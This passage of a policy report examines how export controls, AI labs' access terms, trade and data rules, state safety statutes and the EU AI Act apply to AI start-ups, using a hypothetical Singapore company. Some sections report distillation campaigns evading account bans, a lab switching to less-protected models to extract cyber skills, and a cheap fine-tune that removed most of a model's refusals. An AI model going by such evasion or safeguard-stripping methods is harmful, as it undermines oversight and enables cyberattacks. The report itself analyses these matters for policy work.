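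### Export controls as leverage

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended using export controls to keep AI companies in line. In October 2026 he cited earlier limits on encryption exports and on foreigners' use of technology as precedents (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael said Anthropic had refused to pull back a model with a known weakness and was under export controls within two hours. He promised that the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

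Speed is the best argument for the approach. Making a rule with public comment takes months, and by then a dangerous model could have spread widely. The controls also ended within three weeks, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and agreed to cooperate more closely. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks.

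But Amodei wanted such decisions to rest on outside assessments, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary treatment. Anthropic said the June order fell short of the transparency and fairness it had in mind. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should decide whether frontier models need licences, and under what standards.

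Michael's argument has its own legal problem. Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain dangerous technology. If officials use export controls mainly to make labs cooperate, a court may doubt that this risk is the real reason for the order.

Critics also question whether denying foreigners access serves American interests. One article in Lawfare argues that the United States cannot stay ahead by reserving its best models for itself. Defenders can fairly answer that the June order was about the danger of one model, not economic advantage. But the ban covered Canadians and British government testers, which was very broad for that purpose.

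### Controlling sales of training data

Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that the government should restrict specialised training data, another input to AI models. American companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor make this data for AI labs. Dagher reports that Chinese labs buy data of this kind and use it to build their models. He thinks policymakers have concentrated on chips and ignored these sales, although existing law would let them intervene.

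Export law suits data better than API access in one respect. When a company sends a dataset to Shanghai, there is little doubt that something has left the United States. If the data is not public and comes from only a few firms, BIS could send each of them an is-informed letter naming the Chinese labs in question.

Deciding which data to control would be harder. The same set of solved programming problems could help a lab train a frontier model or a small company improve a tool for accountants. Chinese labs could hire their own experts or generate examples with other models, so the controls might reduce American sellers' revenue without slowing those labs much.

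The effect on downstream start-ups would depend on how BIS wrote the rule. Letters that named only large Chinese labs would not affect the Singapore company, while a licence requirement for a category of data could apply to any fine-tuning data it bought from an American supplier. Neither measure would stop it from training on records its own agent had produced in Singapore.

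## Model suppliers as gatekeepers

The US government required a licence for two of Anthropic's models for only eighteen days in June 2026, but Anthropic's own rules exclude many foreign customers at all times. Because a lab sells API access by contract, it can refuse a company that no export rule covers without having to show that API access is an export.

### From the country list to the closed account

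Anthropic supplies its Claude models only in countries on a published list. The list omits China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and Venezuela, among others, according to *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business may build products on Claude for its own customers, but those customers must also comply with the country list. The Singapore company's contract with Anthropic would therefore stop it from comparing packaging suppliers for a retailer in Shanghai, even though US export law normally would not.

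In September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership test because Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes organisations controlled through ownership from an unsupported country, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force these companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve competing models. The Decoder reported that no major US AI company had made such a change before.

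Anthropic's revised policy on access to Claude took effect on 12 November 2026. Sputnik reports that it applies to all staff of an excluded organisation, including those who work in a supported country. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) describes the policy's effect on Russian-controlled organisations and reports that it also covers purchases through cloud platforms.

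EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that Anthropic has checked some users' identities since April 2026. It can do so after access from an unsupported country or unauthorised resale. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic does not list a shareholder register as a requirement, so the standard check could miss a parent company in Shanghai. However, the commercial terms allow Anthropic to ask customers for more information about who they are and how they use Claude.

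The terms also forbid customers to resell Claude without approval, to build a competing product or to train competing models. That could affect a start-up that wants to fine-tune a model on records of its agent's past work, because those records contain Claude's answers. The start-up owns the answers under the contract, but may not use them to train a competing model. A small model that only reads packaging price lists probably does not compete with Claude, but a general office agent might.

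Anthropic monitors traffic for signs of large-scale copying and for groups of accounts that seem linked. It can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer, or one of the customer's users, has broken the rules. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice, but accepts no liability for the resulting losses. If the Singapore company disputed a suspension, it would have to spend up to 45 days trying to settle informally before going to arbitration in San Francisco, and its agent might not work in the meantime.

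### How OpenAI and Google compare

OpenAI and Google also limit their APIs to listed countries, which have not included mainland China. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) describes OpenAI's products as unavailable there. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring identity checks from organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models.

All three companies prohibit using their models to train competing ones. In written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Yusuf Mahmood says that Chinese companies' large-scale distillation of American models violates the labs' terms of service.

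In 2025, suppliers differed most clearly on ownership. If Anthropic was the first major lab to exclude companies because of their Chinese parents, a subsidiary in Singapore that lost access to Claude could still have looked for another American supplier. But a lab can close that option quickly by changing its terms. Anthropic's new terms, for example, can take effect 30 days after it posts them, or immediately if the law has changed.

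### Which start-ups can buy Claude

For the Singapore company, the answer depends on who controls it, where its people work and how it buys access.

| The company's situation | Probable result under Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|
| Founders are Chinese citizens who live in Singapore; no shareholder is a Chinese company | May use Claude, but may have to prove its identity |
| A company headquartered in Shanghai owns 51 per cent | May not use Claude in any country |
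| A company headquartered in Shanghai owns 30 per cent and can choose the chief executive | Probably may not use Claude |
| The company is eligible, and half its engineers work in California | Both offices may use Claude |
| The company is eligible, and half its engineers work in Beijing | Only the engineers outside China may use Claude |

Part 850 can give a different result in the first row, because it counts shares owned by Chinese citizens wherever those citizens live. Anthropic's 50 per cent test counts shares owned by companies headquartered in unsupported countries, so it would not count shares that residents of Singapore own directly. Part 850 might therefore bar American funds from investing in a company that an American lab is free to sell to.

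Some doubt remains because the policy also has a broader test of control. EconoTimes describes it as excluding companies "controlled from" unsupported areas, which suggests that the founders' residence matters more than their nationality. Kommersant describes it as covering organisations controlled by people from Russia, which could include a founder who left years ago. Anthropic also seems to apply the policy unevenly. Some users told EconoTimes that the company had closed their accounts after they showed a Chinese passport, while others passed the check and kept their access.

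Model suppliers' regional rules still apply when a customer buys through a cloud company. Microsoft warns customers who buy Claude on its cloud that Anthropic's regional policy may apply. In terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) already limited customers and their users to supported countries. But the cloud company has the account and billing details, so Anthropic may know less about the buyer than in a direct sale.

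An unapproved reseller is a much worse choice. The Singapore company could lose service without warning when Anthropic closed the reseller's accounts, even if the company itself was eligible to buy directly. The company would also risk its customers' data, since Anthropic has found resellers that secretly kept users' exchanges with Claude and sold them to AI labs.

These rules can influence where a company sets up. According to the Internet Governance Project, Manus cited access to American models such as Claude as one reason for leaving China. It also blocked users with Chinese internet addresses from its site. Manus moved before Anthropic introduced its ownership test, but the country list alone already made a base in China a problem.

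### What the labs found in 2026

The labs' findings about distillation are the best public evidence of how well these controls work. But the findings mostly concern large Chinese model developers, which have far more money and staff than a downstream start-up, so they do not show how many small companies get around the rules.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to copy their models in this way. Google described an operation that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

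Seven months later, the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports on seven Chinese labs and gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
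| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February total. Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation, and the periods differ, so the increase does not measure how fast the practice grew. Anthropic also made the attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

Even so, the figures show that account closures did not stop a determined company. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that on 10 June Anthropic told two senators it had linked almost 25,000 accounts, active from 22 April to 5 June, to Alibaba's AI lab. At least 120 million of the exchanges in the September figure were not in Anthropic's June count of exchanges. Either most of the campaign took place after Anthropic had discovered it, or Anthropic had missed most of it the first time.

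Each account used for distillation can look fairly ordinary. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. A legitimate agent that calls the model 30 times per task would match that with fewer than 30 tasks. Since a supplier cannot identify distillation from one customer's volume, it has to look for connections between accounts, and an honest start-up could look suspicious if it shares a payment service or a network with a dishonest one. Most of the accounts in one Moonshot operation appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so Anthropic has a reason to look harder at customers in the same city as the Singapore company.

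The ownership test has also had gaps. In July, ten months after Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned subsidiaries, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) summarised reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Anthropic responded by increasing detection.

Stricter safeguards did protect one model, but Zhipu could turn to less protected ones. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because their safeguards were weaker.

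### The September advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of carrying out "industrial-scale" distillation since late 2024. MeriTalk reports that the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build their models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). They added that the $5.6 million training cost DeepSeek had cited left out the cost of data it obtained this way. They said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

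An advisory does not punish anyone or oblige the labs to act. The agencies recommended better detection and more information sharing between companies. They also suggested that suppliers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. For a downstream start-up, that could be more harmful than a suspension. The Singapore company would notice an outage, but it might send its customers faulty comparisons for weeks and blame its own software.

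China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation is a common and essentially neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones. It accused the United States of a double standard and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

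The Commerce Ministry is right about distillation. Anthropic itself calls the technique widely used and legitimate, and labs often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But the American complaint is mainly about fraudulent accounts and broken contracts, which a general defence of distillation does not address. A lab that bought access openly and trained on the answers would still break its supplier's terms, but the case for calling this theft would be weaker.

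### Turning private checks into legal duties

American law requires banks to identify their customers, and several proposals would put similar duties on AI suppliers. In the most developed one, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who own them. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

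The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule by early December 2026. Its identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021. Its requirement to report training runs came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The closest duty now in force is in the November 2026 rule on data centres, but that rule is aimed at customers who rent far more computing power than a small start-up needs.

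Even if the Commerce Department finalized its 2024 proposal, the rule would cover only part of the Singapore company's business. The proposal applied to services that let customers run software of their choice. The company's rented servers fit that description, but the lab's API probably does not, because the customer can only send requests to a model the lab runs. To cover API access, the government would also need a rule for model suppliers. Chatham House's suggestion to limit who may query frontier models would be a step toward such a rule.

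Such a rule would need to specify which customers to check. A threshold based on use would fail because, as the Alibaba figures show, each of Alibaba's accounts could stay below any threshold high enough to spare ordinary agent companies. Checking the owners of every business customer would work better, but it would apply to many companies that pose no risk.

Just Security recommends penalizing the distillers instead, arguing that the labs' own defences have proved insufficient. The government could first add them to the Entity List, then impose financial sanctions under the president's emergency powers. These penalties would put no new duty on start-ups that use American models. But sanctions could affect American companies that build on Chinese models, such as Cursor, which used Moonshot's Kimi under a commercial partnership.

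The best argument for a legal duty on suppliers is that every American lab would have to apply the same test, so a company like Zhipu could not move to the least careful one. Customers might also benefit, because a statute could define control, set deadlines for decisions and provide an appeal outside the lab, none of which a start-up can count on under a private contract. But a mistaken refusal would do more damage, because the start-up could no longer turn to another American supplier.

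### Cost, privacy and competition

A lab can spread the cost of identity checks over many customers and automate much of the work, but a forty-person company has to do its checks by hand. The country list applies to the company's own users, so it needs to find out where they are, and perhaps who owns them, even though it may charge them only a small subscription. The lab also loses the revenue from every customer it excludes.

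Identity checks also create a store of passport and face images. Anthropic leaves the images with its contractor, Persona, and does not copy them to its own systems or use them to train models. This limits what Anthropic holds but concentrates the data at Persona. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about such concentrations in the context of federal AI guidance.

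A more serious objection is that the labs may be deciding who can compete with them. Anthropic sells its own coding agent, Claude Code, and also supplies models to companies that sell rival agents. Its terms allow customers to build products on Claude, but not a "competing product or service". Read literally, that restriction could exclude much of what the terms otherwise allow. Anthropic first decides whether a customer has broken this rule, and if it suspends the customer on a reasonable but mistaken belief, it owes nothing for the lost business. That does not mean it uses the restriction this way, and a supplier that drove away its best customers would lose money. But the contract gives little protection to a start-up whose agent begins to outsell the lab's own.

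Customers can also switch to other suppliers. Within hours of Anthropic's announcement in September 2025, Zhipu offered to help Claude users move to its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. If Chinese labs publish the weights of models they distilled from Claude, a start-up that Anthropic has excluded can get some of Claude's ability without an identity check. Anthropic would answer that this is a reason to stop distillation, since the open models would then improve more slowly.

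Using a Chinese lab's API is riskier than running its weights. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. The requests contained confidential company documents and working passwords. A start-up that had switched to Moonshot's Kimi API to avoid American suppliers could therefore have sent its customers' data to Anthropic without knowing.

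## Trade, data and safety laws that reach products and companies

American labs cannot cut off a start-up that runs an open-weight model on a rented server, because it has no account with them. The US government can still act against the company or its product without controlling chips or investment. It can restrict exports to a named company, forbid Americans to use a foreign technology, limit transfers of Americans' personal data, or refuse to buy a product.

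### The Entity List and its suspended extension

The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS and the departments that advise it judge to be acting against American national security or foreign policy. To list an organisation, officials need specific facts about its conduct, but the conduct need not involve chips. Suppliers then often need a licence to send the organisation even ordinary EAR99 software.

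The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, but Zhipu's models are still in American products. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated them. The list restricts what people send to a listed company, so it does not stop Americans from downloading model weights the company has published.

In 2025, Commerce considered listing several more Chinese labs, but officials who feared stifling innovation stopped the plan, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). A source told Axios that listing the labs would effectively cut off American access without a licence. That overstates the legal effect, although many companies might drop a listed lab's models to be safe.

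Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed requiring the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and to consider blacklisting or sanctioning them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, notes that by mid-October no Chinese developer of open-weight models had been blacklisted over distillation.

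A listing covers the named organisation but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to change this on 30 September 2025 by publishing the Affiliates Rule, which extends the licence requirement to any foreign company in which listed organisations together own 50 per cent or more. BIS suspended the rule that November until 9 November 2026, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce with China.

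The Affiliates Rule is therefore not in force in December 2026. Suppose Zhipu owned 30 per cent of the Singapore company and another listed firm owned 25 per cent. An American software firm could send the company an ordinary EAR99 program today without a licence, but would need one from 11 January if the suspension lapsed. If the company's founders owned that 55 per cent instead, the rule would make no difference, because it covers ownership by listed organisations, not by Chinese citizens in general.

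### Commerce's power over foreign technology

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, gives the Commerce Department a separate power to restrict the information and communications technology and services (ICTS) that Americans receive. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applies to any "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of technology from people or companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct. If Commerce finds an undue or unacceptable risk, it can prohibit the transaction, set conditions for it, or write a rule for a whole class of products.

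The regulation's definition of such people includes Chinese citizens who live in other countries, unless they are also American citizens or green-card holders. It also includes the companies those people control. The Singapore company would meet this definition if its founders control the business, even if its agent ran on Claude on a server in Ohio. Commerce would still have to explain why comparing packaging suppliers endangers the United States, which would be difficult.

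It would be easier with an agent that can read a customer's email and act through their accounts. In June 2024 Commerce banned the antivirus software of the Russian company Kaspersky. Just Security explains that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that Commerce considered the software's privileged access to users' computers an unacceptable risk however well it worked. An AI agent often needs comparable access to be useful, and American officials say that Chinese law, too, could compel companies to help the intelligence services.

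Commerce could also regulate a category instead of a company, as it did in January 2025 with connected vehicles that use certain Chinese or Russian technology. Just Security suggests using either approach to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. The final procedures took effect in February 2025, according to Troutman's *Inside New Commerce Tech Restrictions* (2025).

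Commerce has come close to using this power against AI software. In summer 2025 it circulated draft rules on Chinese open-source models within the administration, but Axios reports that officials dropped them too. Officials considered restrictions again in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that senior officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. After the industry protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

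Under a ban, Commerce could find a cloud company that advertises Kimi K3 and order it to stop offering the model, but it could not recall copies that start-ups had already downloaded. A model can also reappear under a new name inside another product, as the House committees discussed below point out.

### Limits on sending Americans' data abroad

The Justice Department's bulk data rule applies when an American gives a "country of concern", or a person the rule covers because of ties to one, access to more than a certain volume of personal data. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Most of the rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and it applies regardless of what software processes the data.

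The thresholds, counted over twelve months, are much lower than the one million people that usually bring a start-up under CFIUS:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 Americans |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face templates | More than 1,000 Americans |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | More than 10,000 Americans |
| Linked identifiers, such as an email address with a device number | More than 100,000 Americans |

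The rule applies even if the data is encrypted or names are removed. Americans may not sell such data to a covered person. They may hire a covered vendor or employee, or accept a covered investor, only if they follow federal security requirements that limit access to the data. Transactions involving genomes face stricter prohibitions.

If the American company whose agent handles medical bills for two million patients sent their records to Moonshot's API in China, Moonshot would be a covered vendor. The security requirements would be hard to meet, because the model has to read the records to do the work. If the company ran Kimi on an American server with American staff, nobody in China would get the records and the rule would not apply. It would apply again if an engineer in Beijing could open them.

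In one of the rule's examples, an American subsidiary of a company headquartered in a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The chatbot can reproduce the records in its answers, and the subsidiary should know this. Selling the parent a subscription therefore counts as a prohibited sale of data, even though the contract mentions only the chatbot. A start-up that fine-tunes a model on patients' records could have the same problem, but one that only builds a scaffold around somebody else's model would be less exposed. The Justice Department does not appear to have announced a case against an AI company under the rule.

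The rule imposes duties on Americans, so the Singapore company would encounter it mainly through questions from its American customers. Chinese citizenship alone does not make its founders covered persons if they live in Singapore and do not work for a covered company, but engineers who live in Beijing are covered. The company is covered if a Chinese parent owns half of it. Even if it is not covered, an American who sold it bulk data for training would have to make it promise not to pass the data to a covered person.

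### Government contracts

A government can also decline to buy a company's products. Procurement rules do not require a finding about the supplier's conduct, and they reach subcontractors when the main contractor has to guarantee what is in its product. For example, the 1260H list of Chinese military companies restricts what the Defense Department can buy and also affects investment.

Bans on AI products have begun with DeepSeek. Senator Tom Cotton wrote in a July 2026 letter (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026) that the Defense Department already bars its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek, and that other agencies block it internally. He wanted to add more Chinese models and forbid all federal contractors to use them. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies with ties to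 foreign adversaries unless Congress and the White House budget office first approved it, MeriTalk reported.

Cotton was particularly worried that large defence contractors write software with Cursor, whose coding model was developed from Kimi. If contractors had to certify that their tools contained no Chinese model, a start-up like Cursor would lose their business even if it had never signed a government contract. A ban on Chinese models would not exclude a Claude-based agent from the Singapore company, but a ban based on a supplier's Chinese ties might.

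### American start-ups on Chinese models

Most of the laws discussed so far are written for cases where American technology or money goes to a Chinese company. When American start-ups build on Chinese open-weight models, the technology moves the other way. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a 50-page report on these start-ups, *Beijing's AI Playbook*.

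The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere over seven months. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The committees included Anysphere because it built Composer 2 on Kimi.

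Such use is hard to track because downloading a model creates no invoice. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had not paid one. According to the committees' report, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository over a year, and six of them outranked the best American open-weight model. Bot Mutiny found no allegation of law-breaking in roughly the first 20 pages of the report.

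The chairs compare these models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash said one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Phone companies could not replace their masts that quickly. However, models can be harder to find than masts, which an inspector can see, because a customer may not know which model a product contains.

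The report's evidence of danger is also mixed. IANS reports that a Chinese army tender in July required DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, and that large American companies use some of the same model families as Chinese military projects. This is evidence of the army's preferences, but not about the safety of Airbnb's chatbot, because anyone can download the models. The committees acknowledge that users' data is much less likely to reach China if a company runs the models on American servers.

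However, a copy of the weights has the same weaknesses as the original model. A Just Security article cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. The same article reports that Chinese models are more vulnerable to instructions hidden in the text they read, which is a risk for an agent that reads suppliers' websites.

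*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairs' twelve recommendations. They want an American programme for open-weight models, a standard for tracing a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, though companies could seek waivers through a process that Bot Mutiny describes as narrow. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically. A disclosure rule would have forced Anysphere to reveal Composer 2's base model at launch. Keeping a bill of materials current would be a chore for a start-up that changes models often, but far less of a burden than losing access to the models.

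None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American start-ups had already objected in July, when a ban seemed likely. They expected a ban to put hundreds of start-ups out of business and leave Anthropic and OpenAI in control of the market, and they asked for targeted safeguards instead. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft and Meta also signed, argues that published weights let start-ups build on advanced models without training their own. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026).

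Both sides of this dispute have commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain if their cheapest rivals disappeared, and Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. The start-ups' prediction is hard to test. DoorDash's answer suggests that many companies could move to another model quickly, but a company with thin margins may not survive the higher bill.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models, American and Chinese, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and allowing only those that pass onto the market. This would avoid penalising a start-up for its supplier's nationality, but would also require some authority to decide what happens when a start-up modifies a model that has passed.

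As the law stands, an American start-up that uses a Chinese model has few duties because of it:

| What the start-up does | American rule that applies in December 2026 | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Runs Kimi on an American server for private customers | None of the four | Commerce forbids hosting or using Chinese models |
| Sends 20,000 American patients' records to Moonshot's API in China | Bulk data rule | Commerce forbids traffic to Chinese APIs |
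| Sends Moonshot unpublished EAR99 software | No Entity List licence | Moonshot goes on the Entity List |
| Sells a tool based on DeepSeek to a defence contractor for a military project | Defense Department ban | Congress or the administration extends the ban to other Chinese models and agencies |

Dependence may become more visible as the developers try to earn money. Just Security reports that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue of more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Such a contract would give regulators evidence of dependence that a download does not.

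### Safety statutes for very large developers

American safety statutes leave a gap similar to the one in the chip controls, because they also apply to companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains one is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

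A large frontier developer must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Smaller companies that train frontier models have lighter duties, including reporting on new models. Both must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to align closely with California's law, and it uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and appears to use the same thresholds. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

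The packaging company fails both tests. The small fine-tuning run worked out earlier for the investment rule would use about 1/240,000 of the computing threshold, and the computing power the lab used for the original training does not count toward the company's total. SB 53 counts that training when it classifies a model, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or plans to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The outbound investment rule is less clear on this point, so the fine-tuned model could count as large under that rule without making the company a frontier developer under SB 53.

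SB 53 would not cover a wrapper that trained no frontier model, even if it had a billion dollars in sales. Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 comes to only about a third of the law's compute threshold for a frontier model.

California came closer to covering such companies in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have applied to anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a very large model, thresholds that would still have exempted nearly every start-up.

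High thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance and let the state concentrate on a few labs. But they are based on the assumption that danger grows with the size of a training run, which doesn't hold well when someone removes a model's safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites an assessment of Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The model refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests as released, but only 3 to 6 per cent after a modification that cost an estimated $4,400. A start-up that did this and sold the result would fall far below the thresholds in all three states, although it might break other laws.

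### The European Union regulates the product

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system on the European market, wherever they are based, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. It applies regardless of a company's size or its owners' nationality. If the Singapore company sells its agent to a retailer in Lyon, the Act covers it.

The company would be a "provider", because it has the system developed and sells it under its own name. The retailer would be a "deployer", because it uses the system in its business. Their duties depend mainly on the system's purpose. An agent that compares packaging suppliers is an ordinary system and creates few duties, but one that ranks job applicants is high-risk. So are many systems that assess borrowers, grade students or help to run critical infrastructure.

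The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. It must also show that the system is accurate and secure. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which in many cases it can carry out itself, and in most cases register the system in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. A provider from outside the EU must also have a representative in the EU.

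Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Before using the system, public bodies and some private companies, such as lenders that score borrowers, must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights.

A deployer can become a provider. If the retailer in Lyon turned a packaging agent into a system for choosing job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties because it changed the agent's purpose. The same duties would apply if it put its own brand on a high-risk system or substantially modified one. Unlike the American rules on investment, the Act can therefore impose heavy duties on a company that only writes new instructions for a model.

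The lab that made the model has separate duties, which include documenting it for the companies that build on it, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its lab must also test it and limit serious dangers.

A start-up that fine-tunes a model may become a model provider too. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a start-up that builds on Kimi K2, that would be about 10²⁴ operations, which 64 H200s would take about 15 months to perform on the earlier assumptions. Cursor used roughly eleven times Kimi's original total, so it would easily count as a provider if it offered Composer 2.5 in Europe.

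If the start-up cannot find out or estimate how much computing power its supplier used, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of a fixed threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. A company above the limit normally has to document only its own changes, but if the base model poses systemic risk, the company also takes on the safety duties.

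The one-third limit gives small companies a clear exemption, but it has the same weakness as the state thresholds. The $4,400 modification of Zhipu's model would be far below it. The Act still goes further than the American statutes, because it would apply to a product that contained the altered model.

Much of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. Duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Bans on a few practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Model providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Transparency duties also started in August 2026, with a short grace period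 for marking the output of systems already on sale.

For the Singapore company, the results would be as follows.

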